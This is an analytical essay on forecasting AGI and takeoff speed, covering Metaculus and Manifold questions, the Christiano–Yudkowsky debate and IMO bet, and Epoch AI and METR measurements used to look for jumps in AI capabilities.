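The drop in the forecast date during 2022 and 2023 is a better candidate for a sharp jump. In July 2023 the crowd gave a 50% chance of general AI by October 2031. A year earlier its median forecast was mid-2057, but The Decoder doesn't report the chance it then gave for October 2031, so that has to be assumed. If it was 15%, the odds rose from 0.18 to 1 over the year, or 5.7-fold. At an even pace, they would have grown by a factor of only about 1.3 every two months.

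The result depends a good deal on the assumption:

| Assumed chance in July 2022 | Rise in odds over the year | Rise per two months at an even pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 15% | 5.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 25% | 3-fold | 1.2-fold |

None of these would reach a tripling if the change were spread evenly over the year, but it was probably uneven. For a tripling, a single two-month period would have needed to contain 63% of the year's movement, measured on a logarithmic scale, starting from 15%, or only 37% starting from 5%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out three and a half months apart, so no two-month period includes both releases. A tripling is therefore quite possible for that year, but two medians a year apart aren't enough to confirm it.

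Some forecasters give the probability of AGI by a fixed year, so the conversion is unnecessary. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% amid a series of results in mathematics and physics. This raised the odds from 1 to 1.86, whereas tripling them would have required an estimate of 75%.

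### Is the crowd forecasting AGI or the fine print?

80,000 Hours objects that the general AI question is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do most remote jobs and still fail. It also considers the question too lenient because it doesn't test long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

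A Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gives a 76% chance of the second problem, that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't deserve to be called AGI. Only seven people had traded on the market, however, and its author will decide the answer by personal judgment.

The robotics condition limits how the forecast can respond to news. A system has to meet all four conditions, so the chance of general AI by a given date can't be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one. If forecasters think there is a 40% chance that a robot will build the Ferrari by the end of 2030, they shouldn't give more than 40% to the whole question, however good AI systems become at mathematics. The recent fall in the median to November 2030 therefore can't reflect only progress in mathematics or programming. Forecasters must also think that the robot has roughly an even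 chance by then, unless they expect a lenient ruling, which the rules allow by accepting a "sufficiently similar" demonstration.

An awkward definition is worth accepting because it fixes the conditions of the question, so a revised forecast reflects a change in forecasters' views about the same thing. When a chief executive revises a prediction of AGI, nobody can tell whether the expected date or the meaning of the word has changed.

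The conditions have not stayed completely fixed. The original wording required an average of 90% on MMLU and at least 75% on every subject. The 75% minimum was still there early in 2025, but by February 2026 only the average remained. This change can't explain the later dates during 2025, because an easier condition should make the forecast date earlier. It could have contributed to the earlier dates in 2026, but probably only slightly, since few people thought MMLU was the obstacle.

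Forecasters may also not be comparable, even when the conditions are fixed. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters, using the same definition, gave a 25% chance to AGI by 2048. Metaculus' median was mid-2057 in the summer of that year, so the two groups may not have been far apart at the time, although the superforecasters' estimate looks extremely late next to the current Metaculus forecast. More recent panels differ sharply from the crowd. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert puts AGI in 2050, if it arrives at all.

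For measuring a jump, the reply about comparability is stronger than the objection, as long as the remaining conditions depend on general progress in AI. The weakly general AI question no longer meets this requirement, because its last obstacle is an old video game that laboratories have little reason to play under the required conditions. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it for this reason, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the rule about a unified system. The Metaculus median was about two years away in December 2024, in October 2025 and in the first half of 2026, as one would expect if forecasters were mostly waiting for somebody to run the test.

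The general AI question is more useful because building a model car from written instructions takes sight, planning and dexterity. Its forecast date would probably change if a leap affected robots as well as software. If the leap were confined to mental work, the date might barely change, although many people would say that AGI had arrived.

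## Questions and bets on how fast the takeoff will be

Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 can still disagree about how quickly far stronger AI will follow. Forecasters have tried to make this question precise with four targets: a pattern of economic growth, a number of months, a six-month deadline and a threefold acceleration of AI progress. The growth target comes from a long argument between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

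### The gradual view and the sudden view

Christiano set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that developers try to make AI as useful as they can, so before anyone builds an incredibly powerful system, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already changing the economy. World growth might reach 50% a year before it reaches 100%, and he expects years to pass between the two. On this view, a gradual takeoff brings large changes sooner, because weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones exist.

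Yudkowsky accepts that every advance has a precursor, but doubts that the precursor has a proportionate effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile that almost could, and it was useless as a power source. Chimpanzees share at least 95% of the human brain's design but have far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world.

Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness at every step. Yudkowsky answers that a few genetic changes still opened up a huge range of abilities at once. He concludes that such leaps exist and that AI researchers could stumble on one too.

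They also disagree about how much effect weaker AI can have on the economy in the meantime. Yudkowsky thinks that regulation and habit will keep most of it out. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes months. He expects the world economy to keep growing at around 5% a year until the world abruptly ends.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano is certain how fast the takeoff will be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

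### The growth test

Christiano proposed a test that AI Impacts and many others have adopted. It counts takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years and 100% to double in one. Either would be far outside normal experience, since output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

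Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) has 221 forecasters and a median of 57%, which leaves 43% for a sharp takeoff or no doubling at all. Christiano also gave a milder version, in which output doubles over eight years before it doubles over two. Those doublings would require growth of 9% and 41% a year, respectively. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) had a median of 61%, but only 45 forecasters.

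The 57% is hard to square with another Metaculus forecast, a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050. The growth question is also due to resolve in 2050, and it can't resolve Yes by then without a four-year doubling. Forecasters may be assuming that Metaculus will annul the question if output never doubles that quickly. In that case the 57% applies only to worlds with very fast growth. Since a one-year doubling nearly always produces a four-year doubling as well, we can split the 43%:

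| Outcome by 2050 | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 0.57 × 43% | 25% |
| Sharp takeoff | 0.43 × 43% | 18% |
| Neither | 100% − 43% | 57% |

These figures are rough because the two crowds overlap only partly. Still, a reader who takes the 57% to mean that a gradual takeoff is more likely than not may be overstating its chance by a factor of two.

A takeoff can also pass as gradual while feeling very sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the figures look like this:

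| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and slight growth in human output would make it more than double. The one-year doubling comes only after this four-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as gradual under Christiano's test, even though annual growth rises from 2% to 100% in four years. If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans. Total output would not have doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as sharp.

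Metaculus administrators would resolve the question, presumably from published estimates of world output, though nobody would be left to do so if Yudkowsky is right. A Yes could serve as an early warning, since the economy would have doubled in four years but not yet in one. A No would come only after output had doubled within a year, and statisticians would need some months to establish that.

Economic output may also be the wrong thing to watch. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant argues that the point of no return had already passed by 1700, when world growth had only just begun to look explosive.

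### Months from weak AGI to superintelligence

Another approach is to forecast the length of the takeoff directly. The Metaculus user casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long after the first weakly general AI system the first superintelligent one will appear. The period starts when a system passes the four tests described earlier, including Montezuma's Revenge. It ends when an AI can do anything that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best human in each field. The AI may use other systems that it designs, such as a robot that beats professional footballers, and it has seven days to learn or invent any skill it lacks. Media reports and historians' judgment are supposed to determine when this has happened.

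| Reading | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 48 months | | |
| Late 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 and 141.6 | 283 |
| Mid-2025 | 29.9 months | 8.2 and 120 | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.6 months | | 332 |
| By October 2026 | 28.1 months | 8.5 and 117 | 357 |

The forecast length of the takeoff fell by more than a third between October 2024 and mid-2025 and has changed little since. The fall does not necessarily reflect a broad change of opinion, because by Metaculus' rule of thumb, about 18 people posting or updating predictions can substantially move the forecast of a crowd of 320.

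The spread of the forecast matters more than its median of 28 months, which suggests a moderately fast takeoff, because the crowd finds both a sharp takeoff and a very slow one quite plausible. If the probability builds up evenly between the quartiles, the latest forecast gives about a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year. It also gives a nearly 25% chance that it takes more than ten years. In mid-2025, Metaculus showed a 12% chance that it would take more than 50 years.

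The starting point could make the takeoff look shorter than it was. If AI could pass the weak tests in 2026 but nobody ran the video game test until 2029, the clock would start three years late. The end point could make the takeoff look longer, because a system could surpass every scientist and still fail to build a robot that plays football. Forecasters don't seem to expect the physical tasks to cause much delay, though. A related question about a superintelligent "oracle", which would presumably need only to answer questions, had a median of 22.4 months in October 2025, only ten months shorter than the full version.

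The dates don't fit together perfectly either. The median for weakly general AI is September 2027, and adding 28 months gives January 2030 for superintelligence. But the median for the first general AI system, a much lower bar, is November 2030. Part of the mismatch arises because the median of a total is usually later than the total of the medians when long delays are possible. The rest may come from having 357 forecasters on one question and 1,900 on the other.

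Even more oddly, a crowd of 35 people on Metaculus forecast average world growth of 7.4% five years after AGI, with an upper quartile of 11.6%. At 7.4%, output takes almost ten years to double. They apparently expect neither kind of takeoff in Christiano's test to be under way by then, even though the other crowd expects superintelligence well within five years.

The months question can stay open until 2150 and resolves only once superintelligence exists, when the answer would be mainly of historical interest. The forecast might be useful before then, especially if it fell sharply after weak AGI arrived.

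### A six-month deadline

Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* has a stricter rule. Superintelligence must appear within six months of the first AGI, or the first AGI must itself be superintelligent. A superintelligent system must also directly cause significant and disruptive social, political or environmental change within the same six months.

The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. The market's examples of disruption include mass layoffs, advances in medicine and solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics or physics, and one or two of these are enough. OpenAI announced a solution to a famous mathematics problem in September 2026, and most people's lives did not change. The timing of AGI and superintelligence is therefore the harder condition to meet.

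For AGI, the market relies on a general consensus among experts, which doesn't exist. If experts eventually agree with Blaise Agüera y Arcas that AGI arrived with language models several years ago, the six months passed long ago, and the rules exclude a fast takeoff. If they settle on a system from 2028, a fast takeoff is still possible, even though the history of AI is the same. The market defines superintelligence only as "transformative", so its creator will have a lot of discretion.

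In early 2025 traders gave a 42% chance of a fast takeoff before 2030. This later fell to 20%, with 84% on "After 2030 / Never", for a total of 104%. Traders also gave a 1.3% chance of a fast takeoff before 2025 and 1.2% before 2026, which can't both be right because any takeoff before 2025 is also before 2026. The market had about 20 traders and used play money, so nobody had much reason to correct these errors.

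Another market on Manifold avoids the need for expert agreement by polling the site's users every month. It measures the time from when most respondents think weak AGI exists to when most think weak superintelligence exists. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed. This method produces a definite date for each milestone, but because the polls define neither term, the gap between the dates may depend mainly on how people use the words.

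Either market could resolve soon after a fast takeoff, but experts would probably need more than six months to agree that AGI had arrived.

### The pilot on a threefold acceleration

The 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute concerns a large speed-up in AI progress that could happen before superintelligence if AI systems take over AI research. This speed-up would be an early stage of a sharp takeoff.

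The pilot measured progress in "effective compute". Compute is the amount of calculation used to build an AI system. Developers can improve a model by using more compute or better algorithms, and effective compute combines both. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. More exactly, the growth is how many times the old model's compute a team would have needed to match the new model with the old algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale.

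The forecasters then estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

A threefold acceleration is easy to misread because effective compute grows by multiplication. Suppose it grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a million-fold in all. A threefold acceleration would then mean a million-fold increase in two years, or a thousandfold each year. Someone who instead tripled the yearly factor would expect thirtyfold growth a year, which is only 900-fold over two years, less than a thousandth of the correct figure.

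METR found signs in the written explanations that some participants had interpreted the concepts differently. Its own summary may have added to the confusion by describing the event as fitting the previous three years of progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, into every year. That reference period differs from the 2018–2024 one, and the two descriptions match only if progress was equally fast in both periods.

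| | 8 experts | 10 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme social events | above 18% | below 0.5% |

All figures are medians. The month-long projects are open-ended research. Learning that AI had surpassed humans at them would multiply the superforecasters' odds by 2.5 but barely change the experts'. The experts may already have expected it, or may have thought that other obstacles mattered more. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans at RE-Bench, a benchmark of day-long research tasks, since many of them expected AI to master it by 2027.

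The extreme events included the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about these events even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects. So the two groups may have been imagining quite different worlds when they answered.

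The sample of eight experts was small and far from typical. One had a doctorate in computer science, and three others had research experience in machine learning but no advanced degree in the field. On several questions, the experts' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so one more participant could have shifted the median substantially.

An answer would come soon. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by 1 January 2027, so progress would need to accelerate almost immediately. But under the rules, a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' relative economic value, and there will be no official answer unless somebody convenes that panel.

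| Target | Forecast of a sharp takeoff | Who decides | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth test | at most 43% | Metaculus administrators | by 2050 |
| Months to superintelligence | about 30% within a year | Metaculus administrators, from media and historical consensus | by 2200 |
| Six-month market | 20% before 2030 | the market's creator, from expert consensus | by about 2032 |
| Threefold acceleration | 20% or 8% before 2029 | a theoretical panel | by the end of 2028 |

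Averaging these numbers would make no sense. If AI research tripled its pace in 2027 and then ran out of chips, it would meet the last target but might miss the other three.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a disagreement they could settle sooner, but it was surprisingly hard to find one because both expected most visible trends to continue for a while. Yudkowsky suggested some events that would be more likely if Christiano was right, such as average programmers earning $10 million a year or somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano didn't expect those either. He offered a bet on growth, though he admitted that paying out just before the end of the world was unsatisfying. Yudkowsky would win if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before.

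Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students solve six problems over two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their forecasts that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest as below 8% for Christiano and above 16% for Yudkowsky. The AI had to exist before the contest it entered. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Yudkowsky never raised his figure, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

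In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet or other tools, and proofs written in ordinary language. It did not solve the sixth problem, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, so the result did not contradict Christiano's 4% forecast.

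Christiano had said he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough problems for gold, with no partial credit. He later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved Yes on 9 December, nearly five months after the announcement, even though the bet had two named judges and a fairly clear rule.

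If we treat the two forecasts as the predictions of the two views, the Bayes factor in favour of the sudden view is 0.16 / 0.08, or 2. A factor of 2 is the "1 bit" of credit that Christiano had promised Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the factor in favour of the gradual view would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, which is about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano had also written down in advance how he would change his mind. He expected to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Doubling the odds would raise it only to 46%, so his planned revision was slightly larger than the two forecasts justify. He also expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds.

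But the forecasts were two people's guesses about mathematics contests, and neither had studied the matter for long. Christiano called the bet a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in automated proof, so a jump there would be weak evidence about areas where they were already spending heavily. One commenter thought the right factor was about 1.05. Another took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons and believed most people in deep learning would put the chance even higher than 16%. If many believers in gradual progress also expected a gold medal, the result is hardly evidence against gradual progress.

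| Belief in the sudden view before | After a factor of 2 | After a factor of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 46% | 31% |
| 50% | 67% | 51% |
| 90% | 95% | 90.4% |

The smaller factor is closer to the truth. A Google DeepMind system had reached silver standard in 2024, a result Christiano had said would not surprise him, and gold followed in the last year the bet allowed. Reaching silver and then gold over two years is not much of a jump. A gold medal in 2022 would have been far stronger evidence for Yudkowsky.

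One detail favours the sudden view. Christiano had said that a win for Yudkowsky would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the gradual increase in model size, and Sequoia Capital describes the OpenAI result as a two-month sprint by a team of three. But the team was building on a model that had already cost a great deal to train, so the sprint was the last stage of a longer development.

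### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A sharp takeoff would probably begin with AI doing AI research, and by 2026 there was direct evidence on how far this had gone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can already automate a major component of the work. AI systems write much of the code and increasingly the tests that check it, which speeds up the people who work with them. The Redwood Research post on large software jobs revises its forecast for progress in 2026 from a bit slower than in 2025 to a decent amount faster, partly because AI is more useful for research.

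Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Suppose that coding and running experiments take 60 days of a 100-day project, and AI makes this part ten times faster. The project would still take 46 days, a 2.2-fold speed-up. Even if AI cut the 60 days to zero, the speed-up would be only 2.5-fold. For a threefold speed-up, AI would have to remove at least two-thirds of the total time, including some of the time spent thinking.

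AI has done much worse at that part. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the outcome could depend heavily on which papers were chosen.

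AI does better when success is easy to measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of TTT-Discover, an AI method that in January 2026 sped up code used in the protein-prediction system AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human version. The expert engineers who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed. The post contrasts this with Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024 through original research. Muon produced a gain of similar size, cutting the time to train a small language model from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

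AI is already very useful in research but can't yet replace the researchers, which is roughly what Christiano predicted. This should move opinion only slightly, because Yudkowsky also expects precursors. They differ over what happens when AI gains the missing ability. If each new model gets a little further on open-ended research questions, the gradual view will look better. If several generations make little progress and then one model matches the best human researchers in every area, that will support Yudkowsky's view much more strongly than the Olympiad did.

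Companies have also set their own thresholds. Google DeepMind tracks whether its models could automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and FutureSearch notes that the company lists neither as reached for Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch gives roughly a 30% chance that the company will report crossing one of these thresholds by late 2027. This question would be settled much sooner than the growth test, but the company would be judging its own model.

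## Finding a jump in measured AI capabilities

Researchers can also look for a jump in AI systems' test results, without asking anyone what they expected. This avoids the problems of inattentive crowds and stale forecasts, but they still have to choose what to measure and which past trend to compare it with.

### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts developed its method on older technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the past rate. In its example, a measure that gains two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

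AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it is worth more. It calls one "robust" if it judges the past trend clear enough to put the new record well outside any plausible continuation. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. There were 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, but only ten events produced one that was both large and robust.

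These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts picked trends where it suspected a jump. Even so, the average trend had only about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, AI Impacts expects that further checking would add or remove no more than three events.

Most of the jumps were in single features of a product, such as ship size or building height. Such features made up 16 of the 38 trends but had 73 of the 88 discontinuities and 32 of the 39 large ones. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product does its job, and none had a large discontinuity. Nuclear weapons, for instance, delivered about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive, but they didn't clearly make explosives more cost-effective. Single features probably jump more often because builders can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing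 others. Six trends are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a jump is more likely on a single AI benchmark than in AI's general usefulness.

AI Impacts also found no jump in chess programs between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no such jump in image recognition either when AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular, won a major contest in 2012, although that trend had only two earlier years of data.

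### Two measures of AI ability

METR measures an AI system's ability by its "time horizon", the task length, in human working time, at which the system's predicted success rate is 50%. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to the system, and fits a curve to the system's success rate as the tasks get longer.

Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take an hour, and 10% of those that take six hours. Its time horizon is one hour. METR also publishes a stricter version for an 80% success rate, which would be about 19 minutes for this model. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and the model may take much less time.

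Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values:

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* from Faster, Please!. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 update of the measure, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling about every three and a half months.

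Critics doubt that the time horizon can be used to infer much about real work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative sample of people. These are good reasons not to read "12 hours" literally, but they matter less for detecting a jump. If every human time were three times too long, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the times for long and short tasks were off by different factors.

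The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combined nearly 40 benchmarks into one score when it launched the index, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In the standard formula, a model with ability θ can expect this score on a test with difficulty b:

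expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model doesn't have to take every test, so researchers can compare models from different years that have few tests in common. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166.

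AI Impacts' thresholds are far too high for a measure like this. The record on the index has lately risen by 14 points a year, so a ten-year discontinuity would require a jump of 140 points, or seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The same method works if we count months instead of years.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a change of pace among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It keeps only the 17 that set a new record. It then fits two straight lines that meet at some date, tries 5,000 possible dates, and picks the one that gives the smallest errors.

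The best-fitting date for the acceleration was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data to test how much the result depended on particular models. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The data therefore support an acceleration, but its size and starting date are uncertain.

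Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI applied a penalty for the extra complexity. After the penalty, the data still favoured two lines by a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would raise someone's confidence in a change of pace from 50% to 85%. But Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper, which might have fitted just as well.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of trend on four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted each trend to the early data and checked how well the trend predicted the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit across them was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer,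 and one for all other models. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not been training for, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, which laboratories can train models on intensively because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

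### A step or a steeper slope

The lines in the earlier analysis had to meet, so a sudden step could appear only as a change of slope. The April analysis let the lines start at different heights and found both a step and a slope two to three times as steep.

Epoch AI fitted its latest trend lines to data from September 2026. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for older models stood at 132.6 and the line for reasoning models at 137.3. The gap was 4.7 points, and the older line was rising by 6.4 points a year, so by AI Impacts' method this is a discontinuity of about nine months.

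Most of the gap between today's models and the old trend built up gradually. Reasoning models have gained 14.2 points a year, 7.8 more than the older trend. Over two years, that difference adds nearly 16 points to the original 4.7-point jump.

After a step, a forecaster can still project from the new level using the old rate of progress. But if the slope has changed, forecasts that use the old rate will be wrong by a larger amount every year.

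### Is any 2026 model above the faster trend?

Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record at each date, and none of the 2026 records it gives scores for is above that interval. A fairer test also requires fitting the line without the models being tested, so the last column of this table uses a straight line through only the nine reasoning-model records up to December 2025. That line rises by 13 points a year.

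| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Epoch AI's line | 90% interval | Line from 2024–25 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 157.1 | 154.4–161.3 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 158.6 | 158.2 | 155.4–162.6 | 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2–164.8 | 159.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 | 160.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 166 | 165–166 | 162–172 | 164 |

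GPT-5.5 Pro comes closest to a jump. It is 2.7 points above the trend line from earlier records, or about two and a half months ahead of it, which is still just within the normal scatter. Astra is about two points above that line and almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line, so its score on this index came about when expected.

However, a jump of a few months could be too small to distinguish from noise. Fable 5 would have needed to score about five points above Epoch AI's line to fall outside the interval, and five points is four months of progress even at the faster rate. The table also stops at September. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models have since taken the top places on the index.

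METR's measure shows a similar result for early 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% success, but well within the margin of error. At 80% success, it is on the trend or slightly below it.

### Choosing the measure, the scale and the starting date

Whether a model looks like a jump depends partly on the subject tested. Jaeho Lee calculates separate versions of the index for mathematics and software in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, so it didn't advance the software record.

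Changing the contents of an index can also make capabilities appear to change. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index three times in September. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 on the first version and by 57 to 55 on the next, and on the last they tied at 53. Joining the old scores to the new ones would have made both models appear to get much worse within days.

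METR changed its tasks in its January 2026 update, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). GPT-4's horizon fell from over five minutes to four, while GPT-5's rose from 2.3 hours to about three, so growth between the same two models looked faster. Rescoring the old models on the new tasks, as METR did, at least keeps the comparison consistent. Checking several measures also helps, since a real jump in general ability should appear in most of them.

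The choice of scale can make an even bigger difference. The time horizon doubled from three to six hours in the four months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, then doubled again to twelve in the two months before Opus 4.6. If we expect the horizon to keep growing by 0.75 hours a month, as it did during the first doubling, the second doubling should have taken eight months and came six months early. It came only two months early if we instead expect each doubling to take four months.

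AI Impacts had the same problem with ships. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing faster than exponentially. The best solution is to choose the scale that best predicts held-back data, as Epoch AI did in April. This narrows the choice, but several of Epoch AI's curves predicted about equally well.

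Moving the starting date changes the estimated old rate of progress, and so the size of any speed-up. Epoch AI's first analysis began in 2021 and found an old rate of 8.3 points a year. Its latest trend for older models begins with GPT-4 in March 2023 and rises by only 6.4 points a year. GPT-4 was unusually good for its time, and the record rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 over almost a year after its release. Starting at such a high point makes the old trend look flatter and later progress look faster by comparison. Researchers can guard against this by extending the data further back and reporting how much the result changes, though reliable scores from before 2023 are scarce.

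### When a test runs out of room

A model can't score more than 100%, so a benchmark compresses progress near the top. Suppose a model's ability grows by exactly one unit every half-year, and a test follows the formula above with a equal to 1 and b equal to 0:

| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The score gains 23 points in the half-year before it reaches 50% and only seven in the last half-year, although ability grows equally in both. If ability then jumped from 3 to 6, a year and a half of progress at once, the score would rise only from 95% to 99.8%, a smaller gain than in any of the half-years before it.

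In the middle of the range, by contrast, steady progress can look like a leap. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, may be an example. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 88% for Fable 5, while Claude Opus 4.5, released about six months earlier, scored below 10%. Yet Fable 5 was only half a point above the trend on the overall index.

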